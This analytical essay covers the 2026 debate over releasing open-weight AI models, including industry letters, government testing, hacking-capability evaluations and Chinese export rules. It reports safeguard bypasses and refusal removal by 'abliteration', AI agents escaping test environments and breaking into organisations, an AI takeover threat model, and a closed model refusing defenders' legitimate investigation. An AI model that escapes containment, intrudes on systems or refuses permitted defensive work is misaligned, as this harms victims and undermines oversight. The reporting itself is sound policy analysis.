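The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures compare the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, at a one-in-ten success rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

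K3 also shook investors' confidence in the American lead, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on security grounds rather than ban them all. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed that report and added that the security concerns might prove valid in time, but that K3 still trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

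### The letter and its signatories

The companies set out their case in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. They argued that open models let hospitals, universities and small firms use advanced AI without training their own, that competition lowers prices, and that customers who hold the weights can't be locked into one provider. They wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

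They also admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition, since defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find faults that a closed developer might miss. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot.

OpenAI's public position changed quickly. On 22 July Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as being on the same side, against researchers, start-ups and advocates of open models. Two days later Lichtenberg (2026), also in Fortune, called both companies "notably absent" from the letter. By 27 July OpenAI and Google had signed, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. The longer list of signatories on Microsoft's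 website includes Amazon and AI21.

By signing, these companies asked the government not to restrict open weights, but none of them promised to publish any. OpenAI could therefore sign and still keep its best models closed, as it had since 2020. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. If that is right, its signature is very weak evidence of what it wanted.

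The letter is good evidence that much of the industry opposed a law against open weights, but weaker evidence that it opposed a norm, because a company can oppose a legal ban and still think that competitors should hold back dangerous models. Still, companies that have publicly called openness a path to safety will find it awkward to criticise a competitor for publishing model weights.

### Amodei's answer

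Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he wrote that it had never advocated one. The table compares his position with the letter's.

| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights? | No | No |
| Can developers control published weights? | No, and modified copies are hard to trace | No, and it is very difficult to add safeguards or monitor use |
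| Does openness make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can examine and improve the models | Not necessarily |
| Does wide access help defenders? | Yes, because they need models comparable to the attackers' | It may well help attackers more, especially in biology |
| How should people test models? | Outsiders should be able to examine the weights | Tests should be compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
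| What should governments do about distillation? | Act only against unlawful copying from closed models | Stop industrial-scale operations |
| What about computing power? | Give start-ups and researchers more of it | Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China |

The two sides agreed on more than the press coverage suggested. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that banning legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because the ban would be unlikely to affect terrorists and criminals. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. A rule about publishing weights would not stop such a government, because it could keep its best model secret.

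Amodei and the signatories disagreed mainly about attack and defence. Amodei expected that a sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The signatories had discussed only cybersecurity, where defenders can often fix a flaw in days or weeks, so they did not address his strongest example. But Amodei also overstated their claim. He objected to the idea that wide access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", whereas they had written that defenders need comparable models, which can be true even if attackers gain more overall.

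Both sides presented their views on this mostly as predictions. Amodei at least proposed a way to check them, by testing models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.)

His proposal leaves out what should happen when a model fails the test. A closed developer can add filters, monitor its customers and try again, whereas an open developer would have to make the model itself safe, even against someone who fine-tunes it. The same test could therefore keep an open model off the market while allowing an equally capable closed one. In an August essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Anthropic's statement ambiguous for a similar reason. Anthropic supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

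This does not make Amodei's denial false, because requiring models to pass a test before publication is different from banning publication. He also mentioned research, some of it Anthropic's, that might make open models safer. But if no open model could pass, the test would have almost the same effect on developers as a ban. He conceded that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought it might, at least to prevent biological attacks, because those would threaten China too.

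### Who stood to gain

Both sides argued for policies that would help their businesses. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Shepard pointed out that wider use of AI would increase its sales. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many of the signatories wanted to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic's hold on the market, according to The Decoder. Start-ups that build on open models would lose access to cheap models if the government restricted open ones.

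Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and cheaper Chinese models put pressure on its prices. Stricter rules on chips and distillation would also hinder its Chinese competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, where rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest companies. Amodei's rejection of a ban on American use counts a little against this suspicion, because a ban would have removed competitors from Anthropic's home market. He wrote that protecting American companies had never been his goal, but nobody outside Anthropic can check that.

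These interests are a good reason to look for evidence that neither side produced. CAISI and UK AISI don't sell models, though they belong to governments that want domestic companies to succeed.

### What the tests found in Z.ai's models

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model.

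The findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The model helped to develop attacks on software, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open models. CAISI's full report adds that people who run their own copy can get around the safeguards regardless.

SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, was more critical. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites TechCrunch's account of SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI gave it, and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A refusal rate doesn't measure how useful a model's help would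 be.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, raised more concern. The company had trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two.

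Z.ai said it needed about two weeks to finish its security checks and strengthen the safeguards, and that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

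This was a staged release, like GPT-2's in 2019, and it suggests that at least one of the companies with the strongest commercial reasons to publish weights had come to share the concern about publishing dangerous ones. But OpenAI waited nine months, while Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after eleven days, which was three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai could not enforce its restriction to verified users on people who downloaded the weights.

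Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the published model for Anthropic. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the main results:

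- On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.
- On Anthropic's own test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had managed none.
- Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them. A malicious web page could then read any file on a visitor's computer.
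- A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices.

Simple techniques got around the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work.

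Anthropic was criticising a competitor, so its framing deserves some suspicion. In *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Ahmed (2026) noted that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public and that the model needs heavy hardware. But CAISI had already published its own assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The hardware requirement is also a weaker barrier than it seems, because the $20 attack used the smaller version.

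Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April. In July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the best closed models took control on about half of the ExploitBench flaws, whereas GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's test. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two tests may have used different settings, but GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with the closed models of the spring, but not those of the summer.

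Those months still had some value. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open model appeared. This is the best example so far of somebody using the delay that withholding creates. How much the delay helped depends on how many of those flaws people fixed before August.

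### Attackers and defenders in practice

There is much less evidence from real attacks than from tests. On 6 October Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

The lack of documented cases weakens predictions of immediate disaster. But Kimi K3's weights had been public for only six weeks, and victims often discover a break-in much later. Running a downloaded model also leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model was used. OpenAI could identify state-linked groups using its models in 2024 because their requests went through its servers. Investigators would therefore document fewer cases involving open models even if criminals used them as often as closed ones.

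Axios also mentioned an attack on Taiwan's government that involved open-source AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a series of actions on its own. Open-source agents can run on open or closed models, so their use alone does not show that published weights made the attack possible.

The clearest case on the other side is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Its staff asked a closed model to help them investigate, but it refused. Safety filters can mistake someone examining an attack for someone planning one, since both ask how the malicious code works. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, relying on the same willingness to help that SaferAI counted against it.

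A closed developer could reduce this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance and giving them a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company in an emergency can't wait for approval, and the developer might never approve a small company. An open model that staff have already downloaded avoids both problems.

The attackers in this case were agents built on OpenAI's closed models. Withholding the weights had kept those models away from criminals but did not prevent the agents from escaping OpenAI's own test. The escape shows that closed models need safeguards inside the company as well as for its customers. It does not show that publishing the weights would have been safer, since many more people could then have run the same models without supervision.

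OpenAI's leaders still saw open models as a threat. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that his warning might be exaggerated, because K3 had failed to take control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. But K3's failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically for this work.

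### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who had argued against open AI in 2015, wrote in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that open models would do harm but that people worried about AI should not campaign to ban them. He distinguished two dangers. The first was a superintelligent AI taking control from humans, which he thought campaigners had to act against in advance because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thought open models add little to this danger because closed models stay about six months ahead. If developers learn to make the closed models safe, he argued, they will have six months to prepare before an equally capable open model appears.

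The other danger was people misusing the models, and Alexander expected plenty of warning of this. Governments dislike paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly once one has started, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought hackers might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and that the government would then restrict the models long before the internet collapsed. Most biological attacks by people outside governments have killed nobody. Alexander expected AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it made them 1,000 times as effective, and thought the first few deaths would prompt a ban.

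Alexander also argued that people worried about AI would have less influence left to address the danger of AI takeover if they campaigned against open models. They would probably lose, because supporters of open models are powerful and sincere. He thought the supporters also had a point, since open weights may be the only way for people to own an AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He therefore recommended saying honestly what harm to expect and leaving the response to others.

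His weakest step is the assumption that a warning will come early enough for a ban to work. He named one problem himself: biological attacks are so rare that nobody might attempt one while AI was still only slightly helpful. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of progress. Going from twice as effective to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. Suppose somebody attempts an attack once every two years on average, at random times. The chance of no attempt in *t* years is then e^(−*t*/2):

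- If effectiveness doubles every four months, the nine doublings take three years, and the chance of no warning is about 22%.
- If it doubles every month, they take nine months, and the chance is about 69%.

Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. More frequent attempts would lower both percentages. But a government alarmed by hacking might restrict only models that are good at hacking, and put off restrictions aimed at biology.

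A late ban also can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. This matters little if the first serious attack used a model that was only slightly dangerous, because the ban would still keep better models from being published. But the ban would come too late if the published models were already much more dangerous than that attack revealed. Alexander's plan is therefore reasonable for hacking, where defenders can repair their systems and recover from most of the damage, but much riskier for biology.

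### What the American government decided

According to The Straits Times, the American government sped up its work on AI safety after Anthropic warned in April that Mythos Preview was good at finding software flaws. In June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that some of their models had escaped tests and broken into other organisations. This added urgency, but the government did not restrict open weights. On 4 August officials privately explained the programme to AI companies.

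The White House did not publish the framework, so accounts of it come from unnamed people. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it asked developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days of government access before release. It left out open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) described the exemption as "at least for now", and Xinhua's sources expected that an open model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

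Officials said they wanted both kinds of model to succeed. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, saw a "tremendous role" for American open models. He told a security conference that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for Amodei, who had asked for mandatory testing of both kinds.

The exemption's weakness is that the government would examine closed models, which their developers can still withdraw or restrict after release, but not open ones, which nobody can recall. A voluntary American programme could hardly have made Moonshot submit K3, but the exemption also covers open models from American developers.

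CAISI tested the Chinese models without their developers having to submit them. It finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after Z.ai published the weights and released its GLM-5.3 assessment 23 days after publication. CAISI and UK AISI had results for K3 before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights because Moonshot had opened the API first. If developers opened API access a week or two before publishing weights, governments could test every open model in time to warn people, but these tests gave neither government any power to stop publication.

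CAISI was collecting the kind of evidence that NTIA had asked for in 2024, but the government had not yet published a threshold for acting on it. The White House also did not treat promoting open models as a priority. Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include them.

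*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the government had still not imposed a general ban or used the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations, to punish Chinese developers for distillation. It describes a mixture of bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the history of a conversation with Claude, a technique that could help competitors extract Claude's reasoning and train their own models on it.

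## Which developers withhold their weights, as of December 2026

At the end of 2026, the leading American developers mostly withheld the weights of their best models, while Mistral and several Chinese developers published theirs. The table gives the latest confirmed position of fourteen developers. Dates are from 2026 unless another year appears.

| Developer | Leading model | Weights published? | Strongest open-weight model | Stated reason | Constraint on publishing |
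|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (September) | No | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Revenue and misuse | Case by case |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | No | None | Published models are hard to safeguard and monitor | None stated |
| Google | Gemini | No | Gemma 4 | Ethical concerns, according to a former engineer (2022) | Case by case |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | Undecided in September | Muse Spark Open (October) | Wide access, if the model passes safety tests | Written policy |
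| xAI | Grok | No | Grok 2.5 (August 2025), later ones unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Case by case |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 (October) | Yes | Mistral Large 4 | Customers can own and control their AI | None stated |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Yes | Nemotron | Others can inspect and adapt the models | None stated |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Wide access, with a review of the riskiest models | Written policy (December), registration law |
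| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (by November) | Unconfirmed | Kimi K3 (July) | Unconfirmed | Registration law |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August) | Yes, after eleven days | GLM-5.3 | Security checks, for the delay | Case by case, registration law |
| Alibaba | Latest Qwen flagship (by November) | No | An earlier Qwen model | Unconfirmed | Case by case, registration law |
| Tencent | Hy4 (November) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Registration law |
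| ByteDance | Doubao | No (July) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Registration law |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Yes | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Unconfirmed | Registration law |

A "written policy" here is a rule that expressly covers publishing weights. "Case by case" means the developer publishes some models and withholds others without a stated rule. The registration law is a temporary Chinese requirement for exporters of certain AI technologies, and it may not cover every Chinese model in the table.

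### American developers that keep their best models closed

OpenAI listed no open-weight models among its new releases between 9 July and 4 November, so gpt-oss-120b is probably still the strongest model whose weights it has published. The list includes GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI describes as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's API price. In 2020 OpenAI argued that few outsiders could afford to run its models. That argument fits GPT-6.1 Sol poorly, since its low price suggests it is fairly cheap to run.

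Google also sells access to its best models and publishes weaker ones, under the name Gemma. This is the unspoken rule that AI Frontiers described in 2025. xAI does something similar, publishing some Grok models after newer ones have replaced them. When it published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but whether it did is unconfirmed. Publishing an outdated model loses a company few sales, so even if xAI kept that promise, it would be little evidence that xAI is willing to publish its best models.

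Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. Amodei argued in July that developers can hardly add safeguards to published weights or monitor their use. That would justify withholding dangerous models, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also withholds old Claude models that are weaker than existing open-weight models.

No American law required these companies to withhold weights. Graham Webster observed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the leading American developers don't publish their best models, so nobody has seen whether the US government would stop them. It might, judging by a report in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) that the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic on 12 June to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, which was already a closed model.

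Money is enough to explain most of this withholding. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* argued in July that closed weights were becoming inevitable, because frontier models cost so much to develop and investors such as SoftBank and Amazon would not get the returns they wanted from a free product. For the same reason, it predicted that Meta's new Muse Spark models were unlikely to become open any time soon, but Meta published the weights of one of them eleven weeks later.

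### Meta's partial return to open weights

The Llama models made Meta the best-known American publisher of weights. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Llama gave Meta influence over what other developers built, while its competitors earned more by selling access to closed models. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάκερμπεγκ* reports that Meta reorganised its AI work and stopped publishing weights in 2025. The reorganised AI group released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026.

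Dataconomy quotes Zuckerberg as saying in an earlier podcast that if a model's abilities changed in kind and "it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". But there is no sign that Meta withheld Muse Spark for that reason. A commercial reason is easier to find. In 2024 Zuckerberg could argue that publishing weights did not undercut Meta's revenue, since Meta wasn't selling access to models, but soon after withholding Muse Spark it began selling access to the Muse models through an API.

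He continued to defend open models while Meta's best model was closed. Meta signed the July letter, and four days later he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that letting a few large companies working closely with the government control powerful closed models was more dangerous than distributing open ones.

On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. According to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*, Meta distilled it from the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 and promised to publish that model's weights too "in the coming weeks". Zuckerberg defended distillation, including from competitors' models, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If other developers apply his principle to Meta's models, withholding the weights will protect those models less, because developers can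 train their own models on the answers.

*The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's essay of the same day, bases the case for wide access to powerful AI on two claims. The first is that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not historically led to safe outcomes. The second is that people disagree about what makes a good life, so they should direct AI themselves instead of leaving the choice to a small group of experts. The free versions that Zuckerberg promised to billions of people would also provide wide access, so his case for open weights also needs the premise that people should not have to depend on a provider that can change the terms or shut them out.

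On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, apparently the version 1.2 it had promised to release. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta had already released a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September, and would not say whether it would publish that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

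Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take 1,632 GB, which is more than the computers' combined 1,024 GB, so owners have to store them less precisely. At one byte per parameter, they take 816 GB and fit. The licence lets "many developers", but not all, use the model for free.

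Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public. It also said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised to publish the full evaluation report later. By then, it could no longer withdraw the model if readers found a serious mistake.

Meta had reversed its policy for a strong model but not yet for its newest one. Its market position probably explains the reversal better than a change of mind about danger. A company that trails OpenAI and Anthropic has more to gain from attracting developers with free weights, and Zuckerberg argued that restricting open models would give Chinese competitors an advantage. European law gave Meta little extra encouragement. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act has an exemption for open-source models, but that it does not cover frontier models.

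### Mistral and Nvidia

Mistral moved further than Meta. It withheld the weights of the first Mistral Large in 2024 but published those of Mistral Large 4, its trillion-parameter flagship. *Welcome Le Chonk*, a Hugging Face post by merve (2026), dates the release to 29 October. Mistral had offered a preview, then trained the model for three more weeks.

Mistral says it wants businesses and institutions to be able to "own, customize, and control their AI", and advertises the model as one that Europeans can run without depending on a foreign supplier. Free weights can also bring in customers, because a bank or ministry that wants a model on its own computers may pay Mistral to adapt and support it. Mistral's choice shows that a company without Meta's advertising income can publish its best model, at least when its customers value independence.

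Mistral promoted the model partly on its hacking ability, reporting large gains in finding and repairing software flaws. It also said the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate among the open models it tested. But Mistral tested only the published version, so we can infer little from that figure about a copy altered to refuse less, like the one Anthropic made of GLM-5.3.

Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and encourages others to publish theirs. In March it brought several developers, including Mistral, into a coalition that shares data and computing power to build open frontier models. In July it started an alliance with companies such as Microsoft and IBM to develop open security tools. According to Shivam, the alliance argues that security teams need AI they can inspect and run themselves. Open models help Nvidia sell chips, so a norm against publishing weights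 would probably cost it money.

### China's closed flagships

In the spring of 2026 Alibaba withheld the weights of its best model for the first time. Many people had built on its Qwen models, so Webster and others wondered whether the Chinese government had asked for this and whether other companies would follow. DeepSeek then published V4's weights in April, and Moonshot and Z.ai also kept publishing theirs. Webster concluded that Alibaba had made a business decision. By July ByteDance was also withholding the weights of its best models.

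That month Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Webster suggested two signs that would show the government was restricting open weights:

- A company that had been publishing its best model would release one that was only available closed.
- Open-weight models would come with limits that the government had required.

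By November there was some evidence of each, though neither case was clear. Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released its latest Qwen flagship without weights. But Alibaba had already withheld the weights of its best model in the spring, apparently for business reasons, so this was not a new sign. Several companies had also reduced their models' ability to attack computer systems. Nobody has shown that the government required this, but by then it had proposed a law that gave the companies a reason to do so.

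### The draft export rules

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

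The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three thresholds:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is among the world's leading models, which Shivam, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describes as a place in the top ten on relevant rankings.

Core technology includes weights, source code, training methods and important checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

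Many Chinese models might stay below the first threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters active at a time and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. R1 had 37 billion active parameters, so a similar model would need 10^26 ÷ (6 × 37 billion), or about 450 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for the model on which it built R1. Reinforcement learning after the initial training adds operations, but it would have to add a great many to bring the total to 10^26.

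The second threshold is easier to reach. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well above it. A developer could avoid it by building a smaller model. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The threshold depends on a model's rank, so a Chinese model drops out of the top ten if ten better models appear elsewhere, even though it is no less dangerous. General rankings are also a poor measure of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons. Such a threshold suits a government that wants to control its most competitive technology. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly saw these capabilities as "strategic assets".

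Other parts of the draft target dangerous uses more directly. The proposed prohibitions listed in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) include AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The draft would also require a licence for some AI tools that find software flaws, though defenders use such tools too.

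A model could also fall under the rules because of its training data. Companies could not export models trained on "core data", the category that China considers most vital to national security. They would need a licence to export models trained on the less sensitive "important data", even if the data itself never left China. The rules would exempt data that is already lawfully available to the public. They would also make an exception if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as ensuring that the model does not reproduce it. If officials count the share in tokens, a developer with 15 trillion tokens of training text could include up to 15 billion tokens of important data under this exception.

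#### Exemptions

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but exempts access through an API, website or mobile app. So a foreign company could use a powerful model hosted in China but might need a licence to run the same weights on its own servers. The Chinese developer would keep control of the model, and foreign customers would have to trust both the developer and the government that regulates it with their data.

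The rules may still do little to stop open publication. A spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce said open-source technologies would get immediate clearance once a company filed its application. Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If officials must approve every complete application, companies would be doing little more than notifying the government, but if officials can refuse or delay one, they can decide which Chinese models the rest of the world may download. Weights already published would reportedly be exempt.

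#### Before and after the consultation

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement took effect before the public had commented, and it applies until the new catalogue comes into force. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that it covers licensing model weights for use abroad and exports already begun but not completed. Companies inform the government of their exports by registering, but registration is not the same as a licence.

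DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, registered quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced on 22 October, six days after the requirement began, that both had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing. The government evidently did not intend registration to stop all open-weight models. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers, since it announced the registrations through a CCTV-affiliated account within a week of the requirement alarming them.

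The consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin still described the list of technologies and the set of activities companies had to register as unsettled, and the ministries had not published final rules. As Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing was making clear that autumn that it could cut off the supply of open models, but it was not doing so.

### Publishing weaker hackers

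Chinese developers also tried making models less dangerous before publishing them, instead of withholding them. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent reduced Hy4's ability to attack systems before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

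They had recent incidents to consider. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at UK AISI, though it did not try to break into other organisations. In October, CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This doesn't show that the hackers needed the model's public weights, since DeepSeek also offers its models through an API, or that the attacks would have failed without the model.

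Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing material about attacks from the training data a good but imperfect balance of cost and effectiveness. Filtering out attack methods without losing what defenders need was still an open problem when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, but the Chinese developers say they have partly managed it. An independent evaluator could check their claim by fine-tuning one of their published models on examples of attacks and measuring how much of the missing ability returns.

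The timing suggests that the companies were at least partly preparing for the law. A developer that wants to export a model has a strong reason to keep it clear of the proposed ban on tools for attacking infrastructure. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights. The ministry had already been discussing limits with Z.ai by then, so the company may have acted from concern about harm, a wish to avoid regulation, or both.

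Mistral faced no such draft law, and in the same weeks it advertised its model's improved security skills as a benefit to defenders and published endorsements from security companies. If developers everywhere had accepted a norm against publishing models with strong hacking ability, Mistral would have had to explain why it was releasing one.

### What published safety policies say about weights

Any written norm against publishing weights would most likely appear in developers' safety policies. METR compared twelve of these policies in December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The comparison included no policies from Mistral or the Chinese developers in the table.

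Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of model weights, which METR defines as measures to keep unauthorised people from getting access to them. These measures protect against theft and do not stop a developer from publishing its own weights. Meta's and Nvidia's policies are among the eleven, and both companies publish weights. METR identified nine elements that the policies have in common, from capability thresholds to outside oversight, but none is a restriction on publishing weights.

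These policies can still restrict publication indirectly. A developer that promises to protect a dangerous model's weights from skilled thieves can't sensibly publish them, so the promise implies that it will withhold the weights of any model it rates as dangerous. The promise doesn't restrict publishing the weights of models the developer rates as safe.

The rules on deployment, meaning any release of a model for use, have a similar effect. All twelve policies include safeguards for deployed models, and nine give conditions for halting a deployment. If a model's safety depends on filters and monitoring, these rules, like OpenAI's 2024 rules, could allow its developer to sell access to it but not to publish its weights.

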